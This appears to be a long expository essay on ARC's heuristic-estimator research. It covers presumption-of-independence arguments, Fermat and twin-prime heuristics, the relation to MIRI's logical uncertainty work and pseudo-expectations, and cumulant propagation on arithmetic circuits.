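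Accounting for the shared gate D removes most of the error. The output can be 1 only if D is 1, which happens half the time, and then H equals F and K equals G. If F and G are independent when D is 1, exactly one of them is 1 with probability (3/4 × 1/4) + (1/4 × 3/4) = 3/8, and the estimate becomes 1/2 × 3/8 = 12/64. A second argument can also account for the input z₂, which F and G share. When D is 1, F and G differ exactly when z₂ is 0, which happens half the time. The estimate is then 1/2 × 1/2 = 16/64, which is correct.

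For a circuit with three input bits, it is quicker to try all eight inputs than to use a heuristic argument. With 256 bits that is impossible, and sampling would take about 2²⁵⁶ random inputs to tell a probability of 2⁻²⁵⁶ from one of 2⁻⁵¹². A heuristic argument can sometimes distinguish them easily by multiplying the probabilities of apparently unrelated conditions. If someone then shows that two of these conditions, each with a probability of 1/2, nearly always agree, the estimate should double. Christiano and colleagues could not write down a general rule for such revisions or an estimator that follows one, even for circuits, which involve no infinite sets or abstract concepts.

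### Fermat's last theorem, with and without a hidden relation

Fermat's last theorem is a longer example of how an estimate changes as arguments accumulate. The theorem, which Andrew Wiles proved in the 1990s, states that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solutions in positive whole numbers when n is greater than 2. A heuristic argument that uses no deep mathematics gives mostly the right answer.

Fix a, and let b run from 1 to a. The sum aⁿ + bⁿ then lies above aⁿ and no higher than 2aⁿ, a range that contains aⁿ whole numbers. Exactly a of them have the form aⁿ + bⁿ. The number of n-th powers in the range is (2^(1/n) − 1) × a, rounded down. If the two kinds of number are spread over the range independently, the expected number of coincidences is roughly

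a × (2^(1/n) − 1) × a / aⁿ = (2^(1/n) − 1) / aⁿ⁻².

Adding this up over all values of a gives an infinite total for n = 2 and n = 3, so the estimated probability of a solution is 1. For n = 4 the total is finite, and the estimated probability is 2.8 percent. It is 0.14 percent for n = 5 and 0.005 percent for all higher exponents combined.

Christiano and colleagues then revise the figure for n = 4 four times.

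| Consideration | Estimate afterward |
|---|---|
| None: independence alone | 2.8% |
| There is no solution with a = 6. The only fourth power in the range is 7⁴ = 2,401, and 2,401 − 6⁴ = 1,105 is not a fourth power. | 2.3% |
| If a and b share a factor, dividing it out gives a smaller solution, so only pairs without a common factor can give a new one. About 61 percent of pairs qualify. | 1.4% |
| Numbers of both kinds are more common near the bottom of the range, so they coincide more often. | 1.7% |
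| Fourth powers leave a remainder of only 0 or 1 when divided by 5, which also makes coincidences more likely. | 2.2% |

There are in fact no solutions, so the last two revisions moved the estimate in the wrong direction, even though the arguments for them were valid. Of the similar corrections for other divisors, some raise the estimate and others lower it. Checking more small cases has a much larger effect, because most of the probability comes from small values of a. After a modest number of checks, the estimated probability that no exponent above 3 has a solution reaches 99.99 percent.

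For n = 3 the method wrongly predicts infinitely many solutions, though only about three among numbers up to a million. A search of that range finds none. If three were expected, the probability of finding none would be about 1/e³, or 5 percent, so the result is suspicious but not decisive.

The independence assumption fails here because solutions would come in families. Suppose a³ + b³ = c³, and write A for a³ and B for b³. Then

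(A³ + 6A²B + 3AB² − B³)³ + (−A³ + 3A²B + 6AB² + B³)³ = (3abc(A² + AB + B²))³.

Any solution therefore generates a much larger one, which generates a larger one still. According to Christiano and colleagues, a more careful analysis shows that every large solution arises from a smaller one in this way. So if there are no small solutions, there are none at all, and the estimate drops from 1 to 0.

They stress that mathematicians found this relation centuries before they proved the full theorem. But the relation alone shows only that different solutions are not independent. To lower the estimate to 0, one also has to show that there is no other source of large solutions, which amounts to a proof for n = 3. The example therefore shows that a heuristic estimate can be completely wrong for a concrete reason, but it is weaker evidence that finding the reason takes little effort.

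The method does better on a related equation. In 1769 Leonhard Euler conjectured that a⁴ + b⁴ + c⁴ = d⁴ has no solutions in positive whole numbers. The heuristic argument predicts infinitely many, again very sparse. Noam Elkies disproved the conjecture in 1988, and Roger Frye found the smallest counterexample:

95,800⁴ + 217,519⁴ + 414,560⁴ = 422,481⁴.

### Why a deductive estimate might explain something

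ARC wanted estimators to be accurate and also to distinguish between different causes of the same result. In the example of the diamond in the vault, a camera may show a diamond because the diamond is there or because someone tampered with the camera, and an estimator is useful there only if it reveals which. Christiano and colleagues tentatively hope that deductive estimates can do this, but caution that it is not obvious. Their hope rests on the idea that a deductive estimate, like a proof, shows something about why a result holds, while sampling does not.

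"Formalizing the Presumption of Independence" starts with proofs. A short proof that a circuit C always outputs 1 depends on particular features of C, so it shows which parts of C someone could change without affecting that result. Testing C on sampled inputs indicates only that some such feature exists.

An obfuscator rewrites a circuit so that it gives the same outputs but nobody can tell how it works. Sampling is as easy on the obfuscated circuit as on the original, but proof is harder. Christiano and colleagues sketch an argument for this using a strong form of obfuscation, under which nobody can efficiently distinguish the obfuscated versions of two circuits with the same outputs.

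Suppose a circuit C always outputs 1, and a second circuit, C′, is identical except that it outputs 0 if its input solves a certain puzzle. The puzzle is to find an input that a one-way function, which is easy to compute but infeasible to reverse, maps to a given value. By design, there is a 50 percent chance that no solution exists. If there is none, C′ has the same outputs as C, so their scrambled versions look alike. If there is a solution, C′ has a single exception, but nobody can find that out without solving the puzzle. So nobody can efficiently tell scrambled C from a scrambled circuit with one hidden exception. A proof that scrambled C always outputs 1 would distinguish the two, so nobody can efficiently find such a proof without undoing the scrambling.

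This argument covers only proofs about every input. It does not rule out a deductive estimate that a scrambled circuit outputs 1 on nearly all inputs, since one exception among 2²⁵⁶ would hardly affect the estimate. Christiano and colleagues rely on intuition for the broader claim that deduction must identify the important structure. If they are right, deduction could fail on a trained network whose workings are effectively scrambled, while sampling would still give an answer.

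The definition of a heuristic estimator allows sampling. Banning random numbers would not exclude it, since a program can sample from a fixed, random-looking list of inputs. Cryptographers strongly believe that some functions generate lists that give accurate estimates for every circuit. Christiano and colleagues therefore look at how an estimator uses the inputs it has tested. For a sampler, it matters whether those inputs were chosen fairly, but a deductive estimator given the value of one term in a sum corrects that term in its estimate, regardless of who chose it or why.

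Proofs also give certainty, but Christiano and colleagues think this certainty is separate from a proof's power to explain. If so, a heuristic argument could explain a fact without proving it. They expect that if the twin prime conjecture is true, it is probably true for the reason given in the argument from the density of primes, and that there may be no deeper fact to discover.

Some proofs explain nothing, however. Anyone with enough time can prove that C always outputs 1 by trying every input. Christiano and colleagues count this as a valid deductive argument but a bad explanation, because it replaces one surprising fact with a long list of steps that each happen to work out. They suggest scoring an argument π for a statement φ by

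log Ẽ(φ, π) − |π|,

where |π| is the length of π. The logarithm measures how surprising φ still is after the argument, and the length stands in for how surprising the argument is. The formula resembles the Bayesian score of a hypothesis, which adds the logarithm of its prior probability to the logarithm of the probability it gives to the data.

Suppose C has 10 input bits, and so 1,024 possible inputs, and always outputs 1. Length is measured in bits, and logarithms are in base 2. If the default estimate treats each output as a coin toss, the probability that all of them are 1 is 2⁻¹⁰²⁴, so the score with no argument is −1,024. Checking every input raises the probability to 1, whose logarithm is 0, but if each check takes at least one bit to write down, the score is still −1,024 or lower. A 50-bit argument that raised the probability only to 1/2 would score −51. By this measure, it would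 explain far more than the exhaustive proof, although it would leave uncertain whether C always outputs 1.

Christiano and colleagues did not think this exact formula was right. Length is a poor measure of surprise, since a long routine calculation may contain no coincidences and a short argument may depend on a big one. They expected a better formula to count only the coincidences, but they had no definition of a coincidence.

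## What the 2022 proposal took from logical uncertainty research and what came from elsewhere

In their 2022 paper, Christiano and colleagues give logical uncertainty research one paragraph. They cite Gaifman, Hutter, Demski and Garrabrant, and describe this work as mainly about coherence and inductive learning, meaning learning to predict φ(n) from φ(1) up to φ(n − 1). They argue that none of the systems it produced would raise its probability for the twin prime conjecture just because someone pointed out the argument from the density of primes. Such a system would give weight to arguments of that type only after they had predicted well. They conclude that the earlier research may help clarify what to require of a heuristic estimator but doesn't provide a good one.

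If that is right, ARC could have inherited standards from MIRI but not a method. The account needs checking, because people who propose something new tend to stress how it differs from earlier work.

### A trader that uses heuristic arguments

One reply is that a logical inductor already has a place for heuristic arguments, because any fast program can be one of its traders, including one that computes heuristic estimates and bets on them. If the estimates were better than the market's prices, that trader would make money and the prices would move toward the estimates.

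For example, divide the whole numbers into intervals that should each contain one pair of twin primes on average. If the pairs occur independently, an interval contains at least one pair with probability 1 − 1/e, or about 63 percent. Suppose the market charges 50 cents for each sentence "interval n contains a pair of twin primes". A trader who buys these sentences gains about 13 cents per share on average as the deductive process works through the intervals. Traders can't keep profiting from a logical inductor this way forever, so the price of these sentences has to rise.

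A trader that didn't use the argument could also reach 63 cents by counting how many earlier intervals contained a pair. The argument becomes more useful if the intervals vary irregularly in length, because it then gives a different probability for each one. A trader that computes these probabilities will do better than one that uses only the overall frequency.

So the reply works for claims that a long enough computation will settle, as Christiano and colleagues concede. It is weaker for the twin prime conjecture, because a share in the conjecture pays out only if someone proves it. Traders can build up a record on other conjectures that mathematicians later proved, and their trades may then move the price of this one. But the criterion sets no limit on how long that takes, and if the axioms never settle the conjecture, its price can end up anywhere strictly between 0 and 1. An early draft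 by Garrabrant and colleagues gives "the twin prime conjecture is true" as an example of a sentence their algorithm can handle, but their theorems don't imply that its probability will be high.

Someone would also have to write the trader's program, which would need rules for turning an argument into an estimate. ARC was looking for those rules. A logical inductor eventually includes every fast trader, but it doesn't show which ones are good or how they work. Christiano and colleagues similarly note that a neural network trained to predict which mathematical statements are true might become a good heuristic estimator, but they wanted to understand what it would have learned.

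### Frequencies and independence

ARC relied on the presumption of independence where MIRI had relied on frequencies among similar claims. Both methods give an estimate when nobody knows of a relevant relationship, but using frequencies requires a set of similar claims whose answers are known, and it is often unclear which claims count as similar. Presuming independence requires only estimates for the parts, so it can be done even if nobody has looked at a comparable combination.

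The drawback is that a deductive estimator learns very little from experience. Christiano and colleagues imagine that twin primes stop appearing after some number N, so that p + 2 is composite for every larger prime p that anyone checks. They agree that people should stop betting at the old odds, as a logical inductor would. A purely deductive estimator would correct its estimates for the cases already checked but leave the rest unchanged until someone found a reason for the twin primes to stop. They then ask whether such a pattern must have a reason.

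### Whether every true statement is plausible for a reason

They call a statement heuristically plausible if no set of arguments can push its estimate toward 0 permanently. Whatever arguments S somebody presents against φ, there must be further arguments S′ that bring the estimate back up to some minimum above 0:

the minimum over S of (the maximum over S′ of Ẽ(φ, S, S′)) > 0.

Strictly, these are the greatest lower bound and the least upper bound. An estimator is sound if every true statement is plausible in this sense.

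Non-dogmatism would make soundness trivial, since it gives every true statement some probability. Christiano and colleagues describe non-dogmatism as a defining property of many earlier algorithms, and list logical induction, the proposals of Gaifman, Hutter and Demski, and Christiano's 2014 report, which they cite nowhere else. They then question whether non-dogmatism is fundamental, because it gives every sentence some probability of being true "just because".

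Their own estimates violate it by assigning probability 1 to the twin prime conjecture and therefore 0 to its negation, which nobody has disproved.

Without non-dogmatism, soundness becomes a strong claim. Suppose every whole number has some property, but the best available arguments give each number only a 99 percent chance of having it. If the cases are independent, the estimate that they all have it is 0.99 × 0.99 × 0.99 × ... = 0. If the chance of failure for n is instead 1/n², starting from n = 2, the estimate is 1/2. So for each true statement about all numbers, a sound estimator needs an argument that exceptions become rare quickly enough to keep the product above 0. Christiano and colleagues summarize this as "everything happens for a reason", and they doubt that anyone could prove it for an interesting estimator.

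Christiano and colleagues suggest checking the idea against the history of mathematics. In 1853 Pafnuty Chebyshev noticed that primes leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 4 slightly more often than a remainder of 1. Many decades later, mathematicians found a heuristic reason. Primes and powers of primes together should divide evenly between the two remainders, but the square of an odd prime always leaves a remainder of 1, so the primes themselves must leave a remainder of 3 more often. Christiano and colleagues believe mathematicians have adequately explained most well-studied patterns of this kind but proved far fewer. They expect that a thorough investigation of a newly chosen pattern would probably explain it within months or years.

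ARC also looked for counterexamples. Xu told Filan that the closest they had found was Fermat's last theorem for exponent 3, where the heuristic argument is practically as long as the proof. The lack of solutions is only mildly surprising, which barely justifies an argument that long. Xu wasn't sure whether the case counted for or against them.

A stronger version of soundness specifies how much probability a true sentence must keep. If |φ| is the length of φ in bits, then further arguments must always be able to raise its estimate above

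ε × 2^(−|φ|),

where ε is a small constant. The justification is a counting argument. In a suitable encoding, the numbers 2^(−|φ|) for all sentences add up to at most 1. If the estimator is well calibrated, the expected number of true sentences that fall below the line is therefore at most ε.

A logical inductor has nearly the same minimum, but it uses the length of the shortest program that prints φ instead of the length of φ. A common source explains this resemblance at least as well as inheritance does. Weighting things by 2 to the power of minus their length is standard in algorithmic probability, which Solomonoff introduced in the 1960s and on which Demski modeled his 2012 prior. The two formulas also have different justifications, since the one for logical inductors comes from a trader with a limited budget.

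### How much coherence to ask for

ARC's requirements imply the older definition of coherence if the estimator has the relevant proofs. Let [φ] be 1 if φ is true and 0 if it is false. Then

[φ] = [φ and ψ] + [φ and not ψ],

and an estimator that is linear and respects proofs must give both sides the same estimate. This is the third law of coherence. The other two laws follow because a proof of φ shows that [φ] = 1 and a disproof shows that [φ] = 0.

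Logical inductors become fully coherent only in the limit, whereas a heuristic estimator has to respect a logical relationship as soon as it is given a proof, and can ignore the relationship until then. Christiano's 2014 report treated implications the same way, so he may have carried the idea over from his time at MIRI. However, Hacking had proposed it in 1967, and it would also occur to anyone who set out to generalize a proof checker.

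In another respect, ARC wanted less coherence than its predecessors did. The prices of a logical inductor approach a probability distribution over consistent worlds. Xu told Filan that a heuristic estimator can't maintain such a distribution, because working out which combinations of truth values are logically possible takes too much computation. ARC also had a use for impossible combinations. For example, to see what a network would do without a certain mechanism, one might suppose that A and B are each true but "A and B" is false.

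For similar reasons, ARC rejected the principle of maximum entropy, which says to choose the most uncertain distribution that fits the known facts. In Xu's example, a circuit has two input wires, A and B, each equally likely to be 0 or 1. Someone adds an AND gate whose output isn't connected to anything. The gate should output 1 a quarter of the time. But keeping every wire as uncertain as possible pushes the gate's estimate toward 1/2, which requires raising the estimates for A and B to about 0.6 and making them correlated. Xu considered it invalid for an unused gate to change the estimates for its inputs, because deduction should run from premises to conclusions, and nothing computed later in a circuit should alter the premises.

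### Sentences about the estimator itself

Christiano worked on self-reference at MIRI. When MIRI announced his 2014 report, it described the work as a broader look at probabilistic reasoning before he continued to think about reflection and truth. The 2022 paper returns to self-reference, but only in an appendix.

One example in the 2022 proposal is a sentence G, which asserts that some arguments against G would permanently keep the estimate for G below 1. If G is true, those arguments prevent the estimator from ever recovering full confidence in a true sentence. If G is false, the estimator can always return to near certainty about a false one. Christiano and colleagues suggest that a good estimator would settle at 1 − ε, where ε is the probability it gives to being unsound. They would let the estimates for some other self-referential sentences go up and down forever. By contrast, in the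 2013 work and in logical induction, a sentence asserting that its own probability is below some threshold gets a probability at or very near that threshold. MIRI had already worked on this kind of problem, but ARC didn't reuse its solution, and the 2022 bibliography omits the 2013 draft.

Self-trust also appears in a new form. For a logical inductor, it means relying on its own later prices. Christiano and colleagues ask whether an estimator should raise its estimate of X given only that a convincing argument for a high value exists, and not the argument itself. Ordinary proof systems can't do anything similar in general. Martin Löb proved in 1955 that a system can prove "if φ is provable, then φ is true" only when it can already prove φ. An estimator might escape this limit, because it could treat the existence of an argument as evidence that X is high without giving a high probability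 to the implication "if such an argument exists, then X is high".

"Formalizing the Presumption of Independence" discusses how an estimator could come to trust the consistency of ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory. By default, a heuristic argument suggests that the axioms contradict each other, since there are infinitely many possible proofs and each seems to have some chance of ending in a contradiction. ZFC can't prove its own consistency, but it can prove that any given finite set of its axioms is consistent, and it can prove that such a proof always exists. An estimator that accepted the existence of arguments as evidence could conclude that every finite set is almost surely consistent, and hence that ZFC is. The paper calls this discussion of self-trust speculative and advises most readers to skip it, whereas self-trust was one of the main results of "Logical Induction".

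### Misleading selections of true facts

Someone can mislead a heuristic estimator by choosing which valid arguments to present. Christiano and colleagues call this cherry-picking and give a series of examples, each showing that a possible remedy fails.

Several of them use an infinite sum such as

X = f(1)/1^(2/3) + f(2)/2^(2/3) + f(3)/3^(2/3) + ...,

where each f(x) is either +1 or −1 with no apparent pattern, and an argument consists of calculating one of these values. If the signs behave like coin tosses, the variance of X is about 3.6, so X is typically within 2 or so of zero. But this depends on positive and negative terms canceling. The positive terms alone add up to infinity, and those among the first million add up to about 150. Someone who reveals only these can drive the estimate up to about 150, and someone else can then bring it down below zero with negative terms. Neither will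 ever run out of terms.

A debate in which two people take turns, one arguing for a high value and the other for a low one, does not always fix this. Suppose f(x) is 2 for a third of all x and −1 for the rest, so the average is still 0. Each debater reveals the largest helpful terms first. The k-th positive term comes at around x = 3k and adds about 0.96/k^(2/3), while the k-th negative term comes at around x = 1.5k and subtracts only about 0.76/k^(2/3). The first debater therefore gains about 0.2/k^(2/3) in round k, and these gains add up to infinity although X is finite.

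Proving bounds on the answer doesn't help either. Suppose the original sum is replaced with 1 if it is above 1 and with −1 if it is below −1. If somebody reveals terms that add up to less than −100, the estimator should be almost certain that the result is −1, because the remaining terms are very unlikely to make up the difference. Somebody else can then reveal enough positive terms to make it almost certain that the result is 1. The estimate can alternate between values near −1 and values near 1 forever.

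According to Christiano and colleagues, a robust estimate would have to take into account how people selected the arguments. If someone searched for the argument that would raise the estimate most, their failure to find a stronger one is also evidence. The proposed estimator can't use this evidence because it receives only the set of arguments. Christiano and colleagues hoped that the problem was limited to badly behaved quantities, and acknowledged that if it affected all quantities, it would call the whole project into question.

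In 2023 Xu told Filan that one possible solution was to give the estimator everything examined in the search for arguments. Suppose someone who wants a high estimate calculates f(1) through f(4), finds that only f(1) and f(4) are positive, and submits those two. The estimator should see all four values. The searcher can't know whether a value is positive before calculating it, so if the presumption of independence is right on average, each new value is as likely to lower the estimate as to raise it.

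### The trollable mathematician

MIRI researchers had studied a similar problem six years before ARC's paper. In *All Mathematicians are Trollable* (2016), Demski considered a mathematician whose beliefs form a computable probability distribution and who learns theorems by Bayesian updating. He showed that someone who reveals only true theorems, in a chosen order, can make the mathematician's probability for many unsettled statements as high or as low as they like.

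The simplest version of the proof is mostly Garrabrant's. Let x be any sentence with a probability strictly between 0 and 1. There must be a theorem t to which the mathematician gives a probability of at most 1/2 given x. Otherwise a program could use these probabilities to separate the provable sentences from the disprovable ones, which is impossible. Since t is a theorem, so is "x implies t", which the troll announces.

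Suppose x starts at 1/2, and t has probability exactly 1/2 given x.

| Possibility | Before the announcement | After it, unscaled | After it, scaled to add up to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| x and t | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| x and not t | 1/4 | 0 | 0 |
| not x | 1/2 | 1/2 | 2/3 |

The odds on x have halved, from 1:1 to 1:2. After ten such announcements they are 1:1,024 or lower. To raise them again, the troll picks disprovable sentences c that the mathematician finds plausible, and announces "c implies x". Demski compares this to how the Banach–Tarski paradox may lower a person's confidence in the axiom of choice by showing that the axiom lets one cut up a ball and reassemble it as two balls of the same size.

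A logical inductor's prices converge, so they can't swing forever. But it doesn't use Bayesian updating, and Demski wanted a reasoner that would take in new proofs in a way its earlier self would have endorsed. He was less concerned about real trolls than about mathematicians who might mislead themselves by reading proofs in an unfortunate order.

In a discussion at MIRI, someone told Demski that the trouble came from ignoring the source of the information. If a person draws colored balls from a pit and shows them to you, what you should conclude about the other balls depends on how that person chooses which to draw. Demski didn't yet know how to model this for proofs. *An Untrollable Mathematician* (2018) presents a solution by Eisenstat, who took Demski's 2012 method of drawing sentences at random and treated the order of the draws as the order in which proofs appear. When the n-th proof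 establishes φ, the mathematician updates on "φ is the n-th sentence announced", not just on φ.

Let μ(φ) be the fixed probability of drawing φ. While φ is undecided, it could be the next sentence announced, so its probability is at least μ(φ). Not φ could also be next, so the probability of φ is at most 1 − μ(not φ). Eisenstat also proved that the probabilities converge to limits that depend on which sentences are eventually announced but not on their order.

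A reader of *An Untrollable Mathematician Illustrated* pointed out that this leaves a lot of room for manipulation. The values of μ add up to 1, so at most 100 sentences can have a value of 0.01 or more. If φ and its negation each have a value of one in a million, a troll may be able to move the probability of φ almost anywhere between 0 and 1.

The 2016 result and ARC's appendix carry the same warning about selected evidence, and in both cases people suggested taking the selection process into account. But the 2022 bibliography lists neither of the posts on trolling, although it includes Demski's 2012 paper. The mathematics also differs. Demski's proof relies on the fact that no program can separate provable sentences from disprovable ones, and it applies to a wide range of unsettled sentences, while ARC's examples rely on sums that converge only because their terms cancel. The warning itself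 is ordinary Bayesian reasoning, which is how Xu presented it to Filan. Independent discovery therefore seems more likely than borrowing. The two groups could easily have talked about the problem, but the documents contain no sign that they did.

### Random primes and colliding balls

The presumption of independence came from outside logical uncertainty research. Christiano and colleagues credit a 2012 blog post by the mathematician Terence Tao about the abc conjecture, a problem in number theory. Tao's "basic heuristic" is essentially the same rule. His "advanced heuristic" treats events with a known correlation as independent after accounting for whatever causes the correlation, as in the corrections for twin primes. ARC proposed no changes to these rules and wanted to build them into a general formal framework.

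Number theorists used random models long before Tao's post. In 1936 Harald Cramér replaced the primes with a random set that includes each number x with probability 1/ln x. If a statement holds for nearly all such sets, it probably holds for the primes. In 1971 Paul Erdős and Stanisław Ulam did the same for Fermat's last theorem, replacing the n-th powers with random numbers of similar density.

Christiano and colleagues wanted something more general, since each of these models covers only a narrow range of questions, and mathematicians judge informally when to apply them. The models also need corrections, and it is hard to allow the right ones without allowing too many. If people could establish any property of the primes and then treat the primes as a random set with that property, they could reach any conclusion they liked.

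The pool table example uses a method from physics. It follows one ball and replaces the other 14 with an average distribution, which determines how often the ball is hit and from which direction. Physicists call such methods mean-field approximations, and Ludwig Boltzmann made a similar assumption about colliding gas molecules in the 1870s. Christiano and colleagues add that an estimate of this kind would be completely wrong for a physical system in which complex life evolved. Proving the estimate correct would therefore require proving that such life is rare in that system, which helps explain why they expect proofs to be out of reach.

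Xu told Filan that he hoped all the usual simplifications in elementary physics would turn out to be uses of the presumption of independence. The ideal gas law fits this idea well, since it assumes that molecules are scattered at random and don't affect one another. Xu was less sure about ignoring friction. Filan objected that friction always slows a ball down, whereas an overlooked correlation can usually change an estimate in either direction. Xu answered that people can sometimes predict the direction of a correction from what they already know about the system.

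### Bounded observers in complexity theory

Logical uncertainty also came up in theoretical computer science, under other names. In the essay *Bayesianism, frequentism, and the planted clique*, Boaz Barak of Harvard calls for a theory of "computational knowledge". It would describe the inferences that observers with limited computing power can make about the world, even if their beliefs are wrong or incomplete.

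In the planted clique problem, a coin toss decides whether to connect each pair of n points. Somebody then secretly chooses ω of the points and connects all of them to one another, forming a clique. The task is to find it. If the clique is big enough to be unique, the finished graph determines whether, say, point 17 belongs to it, so the probability is 0 or 1. However, in *A Nearly Tight Sum-of-Squares Lower Bound for the Planted Clique Problem* (2016), Barak, Hopkins and colleagues argue that an observer who can't find the clique may rationally put the probability at ω/n, or a bit higher if point 17 has many connections. With 10,000 points and a clique of 50, ω/n is 0.5 percent. Someone betting on a remote digit of π is in the same situation, because the digit is already determined but the bettor doesn't know it.

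A pseudo-expectation represents such an observer's beliefs. It is a function, also written Ẽ, that assigns values to polynomials up to a certain degree, and its basic rules are very close to some of ARC's.

| Pseudo-expectation | Heuristic estimator |
|---|---|
| Ẽ(1) = 1 | Ẽ(c, S) = c for any constant c |
| Ẽ is linear | Ẽ is linear for any set of arguments S |
| Ẽ(p²) ≥ 0 for every polynomial p of low enough degree | Ẽ(X, S) ≥ 0 if S includes a suitable version of a proof that X ≥ 0 |

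The rule about squares is a limited form of respect for proofs. A sum-of-squares proof shows that an expression can't be negative by writing it as a sum of squares, as in x² − 2x + 1 = (x − 1)². Barak and Steurer's survey *Sum-of-squares proofs and the quest toward optimal algorithms* (2014) explains the duality between these proofs and pseudo-expectations. Roughly, there exists a pseudo-expectation for a set of constraints unless a sum-of-squares proof of limited degree shows that the constraints contradict each other.

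An observer of this kind can therefore have consistent beliefs about something that doesn't exist. Barak and colleagues prove that pseudo-expectations exist for cliques of nearly √n points in random graphs of n points, whose largest cliques have only about 2 log₂ n points. For n = 1,000,000, √n is 1,000 and 2 log₂ n is about 40.

Earlier researchers had built pseudo-expectations that enforced the strict rules, such as the rule that two unconnected points can't both be in the clique, but otherwise treated the points as independent. According to Barak and colleagues, this approach missed many weak relationships, for instance that a point with many connections is more likely to be in the clique. They fixed this by requiring the observer's estimates to be right on average over random graphs with planted cliques. ARC had the same problem when it tried to extend the presumption of independence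 to quantities with many weak correlations.

Benavoli, Facchini and colleagues (2017), in *SOS for Bounded Rationality*, used sums of squares in a theory of betting. In the classical theory, a rational person accepts every bet that can't lose money. But it can be NP-hard to recognize such a bet, even when the payoffs are polynomials, so their theory only requires a person to accept the bets that a sum-of-squares proof shows to be safe. A year earlier, logical induction had weakened the Dutch book argument for a similar reason.

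ARC's 2022 paper cites none of this research on pseudo-expectations. The first two rules in the table are weak evidence of a connection, since any generalization of an average would probably include them. But Christiano and colleagues use the same symbol, mention the importance of sum-of-squares proofs in computer science, and write that an estimator that respected these proofs would be a major step toward their general goal. This is fairly good evidence that they had the field in mind. Unlike a pseudo-expectation, however, a heuristic estimator takes arguments as input and has to revise its estimates whenever somebody supplies a new argument.

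### What the researchers have said about their sources

In their 2024 follow-up, Christiano and colleagues write that little earlier work had tried to formalize heuristic arguments, and that the 2022 paper was the first in-depth attempt they knew of. They explain heuristic estimators by comparing them to proof checkers, conditional averages and subjective probabilities. To illustrate a subjective estimate, they describe a mathematician who doesn't know the sixth decimal digit of √101 and guesses 4.5, the average of the ten digits. MIRI researchers used very similar examples, but the 2024 paper connects this one with the subjectivist view of probability, which is much older than MIRI. The paper also replaces the symbol Ẽ with G, for "guesser", to emphasize that these estimates differ from ordinary expected values.

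Eric Neyman, a co-author of both papers, came to the subject from research on forecasting and theoretical computer science. In *My thesis (Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology) explained*, he describes his field as "reasoning about uncertainty under constraints". That description would also fit logical uncertainty, but his constraints include missing information too, such as not knowing how the results of several medical tests are correlated.

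When Filan asked in 2023 about other ways of defining a mechanism, Xu compared heuristic arguments with alternatives including causal scrubbing, a method from the AI safety organization Redwood Research for testing explanations of neural networks. Xu said that such approaches often measure some things empirically and deduce the rest, while ARC wanted arguments with no empirical parts that would apply to any computation. In the long discussion of heuristic arguments before this, Xu drew on physics, number theory, circuits and Bayesian reasoning, and did not mention logical induction. But Filan did not ask where the ideas came from, and Christiano, who had worked on both subjects, was not present.

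## 2022 to 2024: attempts to construct a heuristic estimator

ARC's best candidate in 2022 was an algorithm called cumulant propagation, which Christiano and colleagues described in an appendix and judged inadequate. It estimates the average output of an arithmetic circuit whose inputs are independent draws from the standard normal distribution (the bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1). An arithmetic circuit is like a Boolean circuit, except that it carries real numbers instead of bits and each gate either adds or multiplies its two inputs.

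### Means and covariances

The crudest method goes through the circuit gate by gate and estimates only averages. At a sum gate it adds the averages of the two inputs, which introduces no error. At a product gate it multiplies them, which relies on the presumption of independence.

For the circuit that computes (z₁ + z₂) × (1 + z₂), the factors have averages 0 and 1, so the method estimates the average of their product as 0. The true average is 1, because both factors contain z₂ and so tend to be high together. The method even estimates the average of z² as 0, when the true average is 1.

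Covariance propagation also keeps track of how pairs of values vary together. The covariance of A and B is the average of AB minus the product of their averages, so for a product gate

E[AB] = E[A] × E[B] + Cov(A, B).

In the example, z₂ has covariance 1 with itself, so z₁ + z₂ and 1 + z₂ also have covariance 1. The estimate becomes 0 × 1 + 1 = 1, which is correct.

To continue through the circuit, the method also needs the covariance of AB with every other value C. That depends on how A, B and C are related as a group, which the pairwise covariances don't determine. Christiano and colleagues fill the gap by assuming that the three have a joint normal distribution, which gives

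Cov(AB, C) = Cov(A, C) × E[B] + E[A] × Cov(B, C).

The assumption can fail after only a few multiplications. Suppose a circuit computes x = z × z, then y = x × x, then w = y × x, so that w is z⁶. Covariance propagation correctly gives x a mean of 1 and a variance of 2, and y a mean of 3. But it gives the covariance of y and x as 2 × 1 + 1 × 2 = 4, when it is 12. Its estimate for the mean of w is therefore 3 × 1 + 4 = 7, while the true mean is 15.

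### Cumulants, and an argument as a list

The missing part of that estimate is a cumulant. The cumulant of one variable, κ(A), is its mean, and κ(A, B) is the covariance. For three variables it is what remains of the average of ABC after subtracting everything that the means and covariances explain:

κ(A, B, C) = E[ABC] − E[A]E[B]E[C] − Cov(A, B)E[C] − Cov(A, C)E[B] − Cov(B, C)E[A].

For example, let A and B be independent coin tosses with values +1 and −1, and let C be their product. Any two of the three are independent, so each pair has covariance 0. But ABC is always 1, so κ(A, B, C) = 1. Cumulants of four or more variables follow the same pattern. Cumulants are a standard tool in statistics. A cumulant is 0 whenever some of its variables are independent of all the rest. In a joint normal distribution, all cumulants of three or more variables are 0.

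This suggests a broader presumption of independence, which is to take a cumulant to be 0 until there is a reason to calculate it. Cumulant propagation applies this default together with exact rules for the gates. At a sum gate, the cumulants of the two inputs add up. For a product gate AB and any group R of other values,

κ(AB, R) = κ(A, B, R) + the sum of κ(A, R₁) × κ(B, R₂),

where the sum covers every way of dividing R into two parts R₁ and R₂, either of which may be empty. If R is empty, this is the formula for E[AB] above. If R is a single value C, it is the formula for Cov(AB, C) with the extra term κ(A, B, C). The rule itself is exact, so errors come only from cumulants that the algorithm wrongly sets to 0.

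In this system, a heuristic argument is a list of the cumulants to track. The list doesn't include their values, which the algorithm computes. The following list is enough to estimate z⁶ correctly. The calculations omit terms equal to 0 and use κ(z, z) = 1, κ(x) = 1 and κ(y) = κ(x, x) + κ(x)² = 3.

| Cumulant on the list | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| κ(x, z, z) | 2 × κ(z, z)² | 2 |
| κ(x, x) | κ(x, z, z) | 2 |
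| κ(x, x, z, z) | 4 × κ(z, z) × κ(x, z, z) | 8 |
| κ(x, x, x) | κ(x, x, z, z) | 8 |
| κ(y, x) | κ(x, x, x) + 2 × κ(x, x) × κ(x) | 12 |
| κ(w) | κ(y, x) + κ(y) × κ(x) | 15 |

If the list omits κ(x, x, z, z), the algorithm treats it as 0, so κ(x, x, x) also comes out as 0 and the estimate falls back to 7.

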